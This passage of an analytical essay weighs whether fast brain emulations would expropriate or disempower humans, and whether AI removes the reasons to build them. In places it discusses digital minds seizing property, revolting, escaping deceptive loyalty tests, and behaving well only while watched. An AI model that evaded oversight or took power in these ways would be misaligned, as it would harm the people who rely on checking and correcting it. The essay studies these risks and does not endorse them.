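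As evidence, Shulman wrote that most genocides in the previous hundred years had involved the expropriation and murder of a disproportionately prosperous group. Many Armenians in the Ottoman Empire and many Jews in Germany fit that description. But the Roma, whom the Nazis also murdered, were mostly poor, and so were the Maya whom Guatemala's army killed in the 1980s.

Even if Shulman is right about most genocides, his evidence doesn't show how often prosperous minorities become victims. If a world with 200 prosperous minorities had 20 genocides in a century, 12 of them against such minorities, then prosperous minorities would be the victims in 60 percent of the genocides, but only 6 percent of them would suffer one. Hanson's comparison with retirees is reasonable for that century, but ems running a thousand times faster than humans would experience a century in about five weeks of calendar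 time.

Owners can also lose their position without a massacre. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans in an AI economy to the landowning aristocrats who dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost that dominance within 100 to 200 years. Ems running a thousand times faster than humans would experience that much time in five to ten calendar weeks. The example is better evidence for a gradual loss of wealth and influence than for extermination, since many aristocratic families kept comfortable incomes.

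Fraud or clever bargaining might be enough for ems to take human property. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* predicts that ems would find a way to take all of humans' investment income, leaving humans to depend on welfare or die out. A human who checked an investment account once a month would leave a fast em manager unsupervised for 83 subjective years at a time. Hiring other ems as auditors would help if they didn't side with the manager.

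### When robbing humans would pay

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a post on LessWrong, begins with the simple rule that a powerful creature takes a human's property if the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the human would have produced with it. Retired humans produce almost nothing, so under this rule only a high cost of theft would protect their property.

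The risk of disrupting trade protects human property less when humans own more. Suppose that seizing all human property would destroy 10 percent of the world's wealth. If humans own half of everything, seizing it would raise the ems' holdings from 50 to 90 percent of the original total. If humans own only 5 percent, the ems' holdings would fall from 95 to 90 percent, so they would have a financial reason not to seize it. Hanson expects the human share to decline slowly, so the temptation would be greatest early in the transition, when humans own most of the new economy. Humans might still control the armies then, which would give them some additional protection.

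Both sides could gain from a settlement because war uses up and destroys resources, an argument made in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), a discussion with the legal scholar Peter Salib about rights for AI. In the example where humans own half of everything, they could keep 8 percent and hand over the rest, leaving the ems with 92 percent instead of the 90 they would get by force. But the ems could take the remaining 8 percent later, so humans would need every future generation of ems to keep the bargain.

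### Many generations in one human lifetime

Caplan made this problem of time his main objection to Hanson's hope for humans. In his 2016 criticisms for Econlib, he assumed each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity. Because ems live through millennia in one calendar year, he put the yearly chance at around 40 percent. That figure implies about 100 generations a year. With a thousandfold speed-up and 25 years to a generation, there would be 40 generations a year and the yearly chance would be 18 percent, which is still a very high risk for anyone hoping for a long retirement.

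The table uses a 1 percent chance per subjective century and assumes that every century's risk is independent of the others.

| Typical speed-up | Chance within two calendar years | Chance within ten calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 63% |

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee. He said the em era might last only a year or two and that he could say little about what would follow. In his rejoinder for Econlib (2016), Caplan asked whether his own argument was wrong and, if so, why. Hanson's reply does not address the arithmetic, and a 30-year-old would gain little from a hope that covers only two years.

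The 63 percent figure assumes that the risks in different centuries are independent, which they probably are not. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that em institutions are completely stable and a 10 percent chance that they are fragile, with a 10 percent risk of expropriation per century if they are fragile. The average risk in the first century is still 1 percent, but the total risk after 100 centuries is only about 10 percent, because expropriation can happen only in the fragile case. If humans kept their property through the first 20 centuries, or two calendar years, the chance that the institutions were fragile would fall from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent.

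The risk might also change over time. If it began at 1 percent and fell by a tenth of its value each century, as courts and customs became established, the total risk over the decade would be about 10 percent. Caplan expects the risk to rise instead. In a later summary for Econlib, he wrote that ems would develop a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations, while humans contributed nothing to the economy. If the risk began at 1 percent and grew by 2 percent of its value each century, the total would reach 96 percent.

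Differences between em and human generations weaken his argument. Hanson expects an em's mind to become too inflexible for competitive work after a century or two. Employers would then have to replace it with a younger saved copy or a new scan, so most working ems would be within 200 subjective years of their human childhood. Many would remember human parents who were still alive. Their laws and political movements could still drift over millennia, but the ems living under them would keep restarting from human memories.

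Some causes of conflict, such as weapons production and human elections, don't speed up when ems think faster. Multiplying a historical rate of conflict by a thousand therefore overstates the danger from these causes, though it is more reasonable for conflicts that begin with arguments among ems.

### Would docile workers keep humans in charge?

Caplan doesn't expect the disaster he describes, because he thinks employers would copy humble workaholics who would serve without complaint and leave humans in charge of politics and business. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that Caplan checked 23 passages and judged the book about 80 percent wrong. Hanson counted 12 real disagreements and attributed half of them to Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots. He replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asked Caplan for research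 showing otherwise.

Both docile and assertive emulations would probably find jobs. An employer might want docile accountants, but a lawyer has to be willing to disagree with people, and a general has to take the initiative. A revolt needs only a few leaders with access to weapons or computers, and docility is the greatest handicap in the jobs that give such access.

Docility also protects humans only if the ems obey the right people. Human shareholders would be no safer under a dictator whose em soldiers followed every order.

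### Owned, indebted, renting or undocumented

Hanson says in IEEE Spectrum that his economic conclusions hardly depend on which of four legal positions is most common among cheap ems. This is plausible for wages, since copying lowers pay in every case, but his argument about retirees only works if ems use the same law as humans and benefit from it.

| Legal position | What happens when the em can't earn its keep | Main source of unrest | Effect on people without capital |
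|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | The owner deletes or stores it | No property and no legal way to leave | Human voters could tax the owners |
| Indebted | The lender repossesses its hardware | Millions of debtors want the same debts cancelled | A tax on lenders could support them until ems cancelled the debts |
| Free, renting | The landlord evicts it | High rents and the threat of eviction | Ems could pay taxes, but might vote against them |
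| Undocumented | The operator deletes it in secret | Abuse without access to courts | Hidden businesses would pay no tax |

Owned ems would have the least reason to respect human property. Hanson warned in 1994 that slaves and other segregated classes do rebel, though he later argued that owners would gain little from slavery. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes the economist Paul Krugman's explanation that enslaving a worker is pointless unless free wages are well above the cost of keeping him alive. Russian serfdom, for example, arose mainly in the 16th century, as the country expanded into the steppes, whereas serfdom in western Europe had withered away by 1300, when the region was crowded and poor.

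This argument works at the end of the transition but not at the beginning. In the earlier example, the owner of the first em lawyer could keep the $80,000 a year left after hardware costs, until copying drove pay down. Slavery would therefore be most profitable just when governments were writing the first laws about ems, and those laws might remain in force after the profits had disappeared.

Caplan thinks owners would use terror to control ems. Hanson had argued that threats of pain improve only routine physical work, but Caplan pointed out that the research covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, feared execution, and built the bomb quickly. Their example shows that frightened people can do complex work, though they also had privileges and patriotic reasons to succeed. Caplan adds that an owner who knows exactly what an em can do can punish poor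 effort without punishing bad luck. But terror would also give ems a strong reason to revolt, which owners would have to take into account.

Debtors have more to gain from the law than slaves do, because they can own things and sue. But they share a simple political demand, which is to cancel their debts. Hanson compared ems who refuse to repay their loans to children who take over and refuse to repay their student loans. But most students expect to earn far more than they owe, while an em on subsistence pay who faces repossession has much less to lose by defaulting. If human investors live on these loan payments, a vote to cancel the debts could ruin them without violence.

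Free tenants with savings or a promised retirement have the strongest reasons to protect everyone's property. Undocumented ems have almost no such reasons, since they can't use the courts or save openly. They would struggle to organise a mass movement but could turn to theft or sabotage. A minimum wage might increase their number. In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, Hanson said that the further the legal minimum rose above the market wage, the more eagerly businesses would use hidden copies.

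### What ems might be owed

Making ems safe could wrong them. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an em called Emma, whose developers repeatedly trick her into thinking she has escaped. When she makes an undesirable choice, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They make some thoughts painful until she stops having them, and leave her afraid to reflect on her own values. By the time they sell her, she sincerely believes in those values.

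Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in such a process, including brainwashing and stunted development. They see a strong presumption against creating minds like Emma's and would delay it until developers can avoid these wrongs, though they think safe and ethical development may be possible.

Consent might answer part of their case, since a volunteer can agree to tests before being scanned. Emma couldn't have agreed, because her developers built her from the averaged brains of thousands of people, and nobody with her memories existed beforehand. Even a volunteer who agrees to a week of tests has hardly agreed to put a million copies through them, and a copy may change its mind on the second day.

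Hanson also thinks that possible people, if anyone could ask them, would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. Shulman answered that possible people can't take part in today's bargains. An existing em can have a claim to decent treatment even if it is glad to have been created.

Giving ems rights would raise the risk of revolt in some ways and lower it in others. A ban on deceptive tests would make rebels harder to identify. But a company that regularly deceives its ems would struggle to convince them that it will keep a promise of retirement, which may be the cheapest way to prevent revolt. The tests could also mislead the company, because an em that suspected every chance to rebel was a test might behave well for years without being loyal.

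### People without capital

Even if ems were peaceful and obeyed the law, some humans would still be left with nothing. In his 2016 essay, Hanson says that if ordinary robots did all the work, people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. The same would be true if ems did the work. Becoming ems might not help these people. Shulman expected that almost all humans would lack the skills to compete with the best templates, even if scanning were free.

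Supporting everyone could soon be cheap. Paying 10 billion people $10,000 a year would cost $100 trillion, not far from the whole world's output today. If the economy doubled every month, the same payments would take about 0.02 percent of output after one year. If it doubled every 18 months, they would take about 60 percent after one year and 1 percent after ten. In the slower case, the early years would be hard, because some people would already have lost their wages and the economy would not yet have grown much.

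Redistribution would depend on who could vote. If ems were property, human voters could tax the owners, unless the owners had already bought enough influence to stop them. If ems could vote, they might prefer equal shares for every mind. Shulman warned that ordinary egalitarian redistribution would push humans below subsistence. For example, if a trillion ems earned $50 a year each and 10 billion humans had $10,000 each, an equal division would give everyone about $149. That would almost triple the ems' incomes but leave the humans unable to buy enough food.

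## Whether AI removes the pressure to build emulations

These disputes over eviction, property and votes arise only if somebody builds ems in large numbers. In Hanson's account, investors would build them to replace skilled workers, and in Shulman's, governments would build them to do research and run an army. If AI can do those jobs first and more cheaply, neither group has much reason to pay for scanning a human brain.

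### What AI can already do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test in which AI agents attempt paid freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of its results that are at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the same test.

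AI also does research. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had until late 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

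AI models still fall short of human workers on some tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

In their earlier scenarios, Hanson and Shulman both assumed that ems would be the first software able to do a wide range of skilled work, and the first researchers that a project could copy by the thousand and set to improving their own design. Both assumptions now look out of date because AI has taken both roles, though not yet in every job. In 1994 Hanson guessed that ems would start by writing novels and doing mathematics, and would replace programmers before janitors, which describes AI rather well.

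The arguments about falling wages and arms races mostly depend on the ability to make copies, so they apply to AI too. But unlike AI, a copied brain would have human desires.

### What an hour of emulated work costs

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, by a writer who posts as djbinder, makes the fullest case that ems would lose to AI. At $2 an hour per chip, an em that needs 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. If it runs at one to five times human speed, it would do an hour's worth of human work for $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

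The cost gap between ems and AI is much larger. A leading AI model writes a 2,000-word memo in about 3,000 tokens, or word fragments, which cost between three and nine cents. If an em took three hours to write the same memo, it would cost $120,000.

Cheaper chips would not help ems catch up with AI, because AI runs on chips too. If chip prices halve every two years, an em could match the professional's $200 an hour in 11 to 15 years. By then an AI could write the memo for a fraction of a cent, and few employers would still pay $200.

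An em is expensive because it has to reproduce a brain that evolved under tight limits. Neurons can learn only in ways their chemistry allows, and much of what they do has little to do with abstract thought. Engineers might train a smaller neural network to imitate the em, a process called distillation. One estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's mental work is about a thousandth of that needed to simulate its cells. If the price fell by the same factor, an hour would cost $40 and the memo $120. That would be cheaper than the human professional but still over a thousand times what the AI costs.

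djbinder also doubts that a distilled em would remain faithful to the original for long. Engineers could probably copy the next few seconds of its behaviour, but to capture how its beliefs change over months, they might have to run the full em for months first.

These comparisons matter only for work that AI can do well. Epoch's results show that AI still can't do some work in 2026, but the first em is probably decades away. In a passage that djbinder quotes from Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that the first human emulation could arrive in the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Ems would have a large market then only if human brains could still do work that AI couldn't.

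### Why Hanson still expects ems

Hanson thinks AI will leave such gaps. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an interviewer asked him for the year by which he was 50 percent confident of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he answered that it probably wouldn't arrive until 2150. He recalled that AI demonstrations in 1983 impressed him so much that he left graduate school, thinking machines must be close to surpassing people. In 2026, he was still giving talks on *The Age of Em*, including one for the Foresight Institute in Puerto Rico.

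In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, an earlier post written before today's language models, Hanson argues that a new technology replaces an old one completely only if it is better almost everywhere. Air conditioning took over in hot, rich places, but people with cars still walk because journeys vary so much. Mental work varies even more. Humans might still lose nearly all of it to AI, because computer hardware keeps improving and brains don't. Ems would remove that handicap by running on the same hardware as AI, and could then take back many of the jobs humans had lost.

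Hanson also expected brains to remain better at some tasks because their parts work together closely. Programmers build artificial software from separate modules, which makes it quicker to write but also quicker to become outdated. He later put the chance that his book would be a useful guide to the future at 80 percent, far above the figure in the book itself. He thought the scenario would still be relevant even if ems earned only 10 percent of the world's income.

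He is right that an older technology can survive in niches, but sharing hardware with AI would not make ems equal competitors. By djbinder's figures, the 20,000 chips that run one em could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An employer would therefore choose the em only for work that AI did extremely badly or couldn't do at all. There may be enough of that work to employ a few ems, but ems could account for a tenth of the world's income only if there were a great deal of it.

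Hanson's other main assumption was that AI would improve gradually. He called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find an insight that suddenly gave it a system better than people at nearly everything. That hasn't happened, and he may well be right that it won't. But ems can lose their market without such a breakthrough, because AI systems from several competing companies can together take over the work. The Remote Labor Index covers only freelance projects, but its rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months is much faster than one would expect if AGI were more than a century away.

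### Why an arms race would favour AI

An arms race would give a government even stronger reasons to choose AI, though it might pay more for ems than any business would. With ten million chips, it could run about 500 ems, or between 625,000 and 1.25 million copies of a leading AI model. It would also have to wait for the ems. Even after AGI arrives, djbinder thinks building the first em would take at least six months, and more likely over a year. A government that expects its rival to pull ahead within months can't wait that long.

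This weakens Miller's forecast of a Manhattan Project for ems and Shulman's scenario of a state that uses ems to take over the world. Both could still happen with AI instead of ems, but the state would then have to worry about whether its AI was loyal. Shulman hoped to solve that problem for ems by choosing which people to copy.

### Four thousand years to make AI safe

That hope was behind an older argument for building ems before AI, which Salamon presented in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. She did not expect a world of ems to last, because if human researchers can design AGI, ems can design it sooner. She wanted the ems to use their speed to make AGI safe.

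Salamon's example was the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. If a project with a four-year lead had ems that ran a thousand times faster than people, its ems could do 4,000 years of thinking before its rivals caught up. The project would have time to be careful, whereas one racing at human speed might give up safety to finish sooner.

The argument depends on both the length of the lead and the speed of the ems.

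| Lead in calendar time | Five times human speed | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 15 months | 25 years | 250 years |
| Four years | 20 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |

Early ems would belong in the first column if djbinder is right about their speed. Twenty years is still a long time to think about safety, but a team of biological researchers with a four-year lead could do as much work by hiring five times as many people, if they could divide it among themselves.

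Thinking faster would not make experiments faster, either. If testing an AI model keeps a group of computers busy for a month, an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience the wait as 83 years. The project would have 4,000 subjective years for mathematics but only four calendar years for experiments. Salamon saw an advantage in this, because computers would seem to the ems to improve very slowly, making it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were testing. The extra thinking time would help most if AI safety is mainly a theoretical problem, and much less if researchers can learn what a model does only by training and testing it.

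Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, also preferred that ems come first. He compared them with AI designed from scratch and with neuromorphic AI, which borrows some principles from the brain without copying a particular person. Following Bostrom, he considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three, because it would be as messy as a brain without necessarily having compassion. An em of a decent person would have compassion from the start, and psychologists already know something about detecting antisocial people.

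Bostrom objected that building ems first would mean two dangerous transitions, because somebody would still build the more powerful designed AI later. Eth replied that the second transition would be much safer if fast, capable ems managed it.

Both arguments require ems to arrive first, which was the part Salamon was least certain about. Some people still support rushing emulation, and the organiser of *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue that included Sandberg, described one such plan as "huge if true". But a commenter in *I think you’re overly confident that WBE would be irrelevant* thinks ems are very unlikely to come before AGI, even with targeted funding. Salamon also saw that better computers, brain imaging and models of neurons would speed up brain-like AI, so trying to get ems first might produce AI sooner.

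### The danger of half a brain

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* turns Salamon's doubt into an argument against the whole field. It says a complete human em would be very helpful, because it could make itself more intelligent and then prevent a disaster with AI. But for years before that, researchers will have only partial emulations, such as a good model of one cell type or of a mouse's cortex. AI developers could take such a part, enlarge it and train it for their own purposes. The part might then give an AI some of a brain's ability to learn without any of a person's concern for others.

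On this view, solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem makes the world more dangerous, and only the last few percent make it safer. Suppose a finished em would lower the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, while a project that stalled partway would raise it by 1. The project would be worth starting only if its chance of success were better than 1 in 11. Since AI will probably arrive first, an em project's chance of finishing in time to help looks lower than that.

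One commenter on the post agrees with it about projects that aim at a complete em but defends mapping the brain's wiring. The commenter thinks a complete map of the cortex would reveal little new about how it learns, because it is a fairly uniform learning system that tens of thousands of papers have already described. The commenter considers it more useful to map the older regions that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and scientists characterise about ten a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map could show which groups to study first, and might help AI researchers give a machine kinder motives.

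Another commenter thinks the danger hardly matters, because AI companies are already improving their systems without help from brain research. If governments ban AI research, the companies can't use partial emulations, and if they don't, superintelligence will come anyway. The post's author answers that this contradicts the reason for wanting ems. If an em could do something important that AI can't, the emulation project must have put that ability into a computer before it finished, and an AI company could have taken it. A ban might not help, because work on partial emulations would amount to AI research under another name.

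This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that ems will outthink AI, but a much weaker one to someone who wants ems for another reason, such as surviving death, because those ems don't need any ability that AI lacks. The danger from partial emulations should also shrink as AI improves, since fewer abilities will be left to take from the brain.

djbinder tries to put a number on the danger. Of 20 major advances in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, only two owed a lot to neuroscience, and the later one dates from 1989. He assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3 percent of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7 percent of what the world spends each year on the relevant kind of neuroscience. Multiplying the two suggests that such an investment would bring AGI forward by about a day. This is reassuring about small grants. It says less about a project that gets close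 to success, because no past research came anywhere near a working human brain.

### Why people might build ems after AI

Four motives for building an em, other than wages and the arms race, could survive the arrival of AI. The writers discussed here mention most of them, but the descriptions of the first people emulated and the societies that would follow are inferences, apart from Eth's remarks on who would be chosen.

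**AI could make emulation much easier.** Salamon raised the possibility that a limited form of AGI might build the first emulation, and djbinder estimates how long the steps would take. AI could design the experiments and trace the neurons, but working out how neurons change as they learn would still take 3 to 12 months, because neurons grown in the laboratory need one to three months to mature and AI couldn't make them grow faster. Emulating a mouse and checking its behaviour would take another two to four months, and scanning a person would take two to four more.

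The motive here would be curiosity or medicine. Asimov Press describes a working brain model as a way to study disease and consciousness that combines the realism of a living brain with the convenience of software. The first people emulated might be donors who had agreed to have their brains preserved after death. There would not be many of them, because scanning one brain a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, by djbinder's estimate. A few dozen ems might live as research subjects in an economy run by AI. They would have no more power than patients in a clinical trial, and their welfare would depend on the ethics committees that supervised them.

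**Some people will want to survive, or to keep up with AI.** One commenter on the partial-emulation post is interested in ems mainly as a way to revive people whose brains have been preserved, and expects this to happen only after AI has transformed the world, if at all. The first customers would be preserved people whose relatives or trusts could pay, and rich people who are dying. At $40,000 an hour, an em costs about $350 million a year to run. If chip prices halve every two years, the yearly cost will take about 30 years to fall to $10,000, but preserved brains can be stored until then.

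These ems would resemble retirees more than workers. Nobody would profit from copying them, so there might be only one of each. They would still risk losing their hardware, because AI companies would want the same chips. To keep its hardware, an em would have to pay as much rent as 1,250 or more copies of an AI model could earn on it. Many of the ems would therefore need savings that grew as fast as the AI economy, or a legal right to computing time. They would have no more control over that economy than the biological humans who lived on investments in Hanson's scenario.

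Ambitious people might want more than survival. If ems could run faster than humans and improve their own minds, anyone who couldn't afford to do the same would fall behind. Another commenter on the same post expects this to produce a very unequal society, and points out that powerful people have rarely treated the powerless well. Self-improvement could also harm the ems themselves. djbinder expects it would be hard to make a person much more intelligent safely, since small changes in brain chemistry can already alter someone's personality.

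**A government that didn't trust AI with weapons might want ems to supervise it.** It would probably copy people with long records of loyalty, as in Shulman's state project. Fifty such ems would cost about $17.5 billion a year to run at early prices, which a large country could afford. Salamon suggested that after the kind of tests Shulman described, a government could place the ems in narrow roles where it could predict their behaviour.

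djbinder finds this unconvincing. Biological officials with AI tools would cost far less, and researchers can already see much more of what happens inside an AI model than inside a person. An em with slightly wrong rules for learning might also be "effectively drunk or insane". These are strong reasons for a careful government to wait, but a frightened one might not listen to them. If it went ahead, AI would do most of the work while a small group of copied officials controlled the army. That group would have most of the power of Shulman's singleton without making up much of the population, so human citizens would face the same danger of a permanent dictatorship.

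**Governments might ban AI but allow ems.** For djbinder, this is the one case in which money spent on emulation now could matter much. Suppose the world agrees to stop developing AI, the agreement has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and it takes T months to build ems. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the ban would have collapsed during those months. The probability of that is about

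h · Δ · e^(−hT)

which is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). djbinder sets T at 12 months and estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save about 0.3 months. At best, that raises the chance of having ems in time by 0.9 percent. A shorter ban would probably collapse before any ems were ready, and a longer one would leave enough time anyway.

Because the timing probably won't be ideal, he uses 0.3 percent instead. He then assumes a 10 percent chance that ems would be useful for safety, a 10 percent chance that such a ban is politically possible in that case, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if the ems arrive in time. Multiplying these figures gives a 3 in a million reduction in the risk of catastrophe for $100 million. He concludes that the investment is probably not worthwhile.

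That conclusion depends on how else the money could be spent. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the estimate implies 24,000 lives saved on average, at about $4,200 each. Many health programmes cost more than that per life, so djbinder must be comparing emulation with other ways of reducing the risk from AI, which he expects to be more cost-effective. His inputs are also rough guesses, and the estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low.

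The 12-month figure is the weakest, because it assumes that AGI helps to build the ems. A ban strict enough to prevent dangerous AI might also prevent that help. If ems took 20 years instead, saving 0.3 months would raise the chance of having them in time by at most 0.05 percent, though early research would then probably save more time.

A ban of this kind would also be hard to enforce. Counting chips would not be enough, because a company could train AI on the same machines that run ems. Inspectors would have to check what every large computer was doing, perhaps with help from Shulman's forgetful inspection teams. They would also need to stop anyone from turning partial emulations into AI.

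If the ban held, profit and military rivalry would again favour ems. The first ems might be scientists whom the public trusted to work on AI safety. Eth expects people to choose ems more ethical than themselves, at least while the technology is new and people are debating who should be copied. But he says market competition would probably override this preference once ems became cheaper than human workers, because employers would copy whoever was most profitable.

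At early prices, that would take another 11 to 15 years of falling chip costs. If the ban lasted that long, something like Hanson's economy could still emerge, with many families of copies competing for work. If the ban collapsed sooner, AI would take over the market before ems had much of a share, leaving a few expensive ems valued mainly for their advice.
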